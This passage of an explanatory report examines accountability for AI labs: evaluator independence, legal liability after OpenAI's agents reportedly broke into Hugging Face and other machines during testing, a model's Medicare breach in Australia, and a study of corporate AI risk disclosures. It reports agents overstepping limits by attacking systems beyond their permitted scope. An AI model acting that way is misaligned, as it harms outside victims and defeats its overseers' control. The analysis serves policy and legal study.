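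Redactions can still remove a great deal, as they did from METR's study of AI research at Anthropic, published three weeks later. METR had agreed that Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but it kept the right to disclose this and to list the important subjects it couldn't discuss. That right is valuable because it at least lets readers know how much they are taking on trust.

Evaluators' financial ties to the labs they assess are also a problem. Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first "embedded evaluator", an outsider who works inside the company. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two firms have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide reported that a group of evaluators had objected in an open letter to embedded evaluators doing other significant business with the labs they assess. Their objection seems right, because an evaluator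 with a valuable partnership to protect has a reason to be lenient, however honest its staff are.

Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House in 2026 that commits them to working with independent auditors or evaluators. The companies still have considerable control over what outsiders examine and publish. The US Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into AI labs, which could produce evidence that the labs would not have volunteered.

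### Can a company commit a crime that nobody ordered?

A person who broke into Hugging Face the way OpenAI's agents did could go to prison. Prosecuting OpenAI would be much harder, because computer crime laws generally require that someone intended the unauthorized access. The main American law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without permission. Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires an intention to gain access and knowledge that the access is unauthorized. A company can commit such crimes through its employees, but a model isn't an employee, and the law doesn't treat it as a person with intentions.

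Someone who releases a program can be convicted even if it does more than they wanted. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm that spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. He said he hadn't meant to cause damage, but in 1991 an appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended the worm to enter other people's computers. OpenAI's staff intended their agents to break into practice programs. They knew by 27 June that the agents were attacking other machines on OpenAI's own network, but there is no public evidence that they knew Hugging Face was involved before 20 July.

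A criminal case over the July incidents therefore looks weak. It would be stronger against a lab that had read about them, knew its model behaved the same way and still ran it with an open connection. Even then, prosecutors would have to show that someone knew a break-in was practically certain, since carelessness is usually not enough. Joseph Steinberg's proposal to hold owners criminally responsible for hacking by their AI would probably require a new law.

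The victim of an intrusion has a better chance with a civil claim for negligence, which doesn't require intent. The victim would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused its losses. OpenAI would find it hard to defend restarting the test on 7 July. It could answer that Hugging Face's own configuration error made the attack much worse, which might reduce any award. American courts also often limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act doesn't allow civil claims for negligently designed software.

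A company probably can't avoid liability by blaming the model. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, rejecting the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the system caused the harm autonomously. The developer can still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm. But each published incident makes that argument harder for the next company to make, which may be one reason some companies prefer not to publish their incidents.

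### Australia after the Medicare breach

The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach about three months late. By November, Information Age was reporting that the government planned a crackdown on AI.

Existing Australian law gives the government some options, but it doesn't fit the case well. The offence of unauthorized access again requires intention and knowledge. Under an unusual rule in Australia's federal criminal code, prosecutors can sometimes prove a company's state of mind by showing that its culture encouraged or tolerated lawbreaking. That could matter for a lab that kept ignoring warnings about its AI agents. But the act itself, which a model carried out in June, would normally still have to be carried out by a human employee, officer or agent of the company.

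Australia's data breach rules require an organization that holds personal information to tell the people affected by a serious breach. They don't require an outside developer to notify the organization if the developer's agent breaks into its systems. AI incident rules in California, New York and the EU leave the same gap, because they require reports to authorities but not to victims. Requiring developers to warn victims promptly would be a modest reform, and a warning would have been more useful to the portal's operators than a report to a California state office. OpenAI's new incident plan covers notifying affected parties, but the company will decide when this is appropriate.

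### What companies tell their investors

Companies that sell shares in the United States must also warn investors about important risks, and they can face legal claims for misleading statements. In a study published in November 2026, Allmendinger and colleagues tested how well these warnings cover AI. They collected 9,001 incidents of all kinds in which AI had caused harm, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies involved. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare what a company had told investors before and after.

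In half of these cases (950), the company did not mention that type of risk before the incident or in its next regular filing. In 845 cases (44.5%), it mentioned the risk both times, and in 99 it mentioned it only afterwards. In the remaining seven, it had mentioned the risk before the incident but dropped it afterwards for unrelated reasons.

The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, which include security flaws, unreliable behaviour and false information, but for only 2% of harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation. This is probably because the legal test is what a reasonable investor would consider important. A company may lose money when its product fails, whereas disinformation mostly harms the public. Coverage of system failures has also improved, with companies leaving out 61% of them in 2016–19 and 19% in 2024–26.

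The 67% figure is less encouraging for security at AI labs than it looks, because the researchers counted a risk as disclosed if the company had warned about that general type of problem. One sentence about possible security flaws could therefore cover many incidents. Companies rarely said that anything had happened. They reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents themselves (1.7%), and only 23 incidents led them to revise a warning to mention the technology or harm involved. Meta's January 2026 annual filing, for example, warned that prompt injection and errors by AI agents might occur.

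The researchers used Claude models to classify most of the material, but a human coder's classifications closely matched the main model's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages. The results also held when the researchers compared different harms within the same companies, so a few companies that say more than others can't explain the pattern.

The study's largest gap is that it had to leave out private companies, which don't file these reports. They include OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents in the databases than any company except Alphabet, and Anthropic, which was also near the top. A lab that sold shares to the public would come under these rules, and it would probably warn investors that its agents might one day break into someone else's systems. Judging by the 1,901 incidents, it would be much less likely to tell them about a break-in that had already happened.
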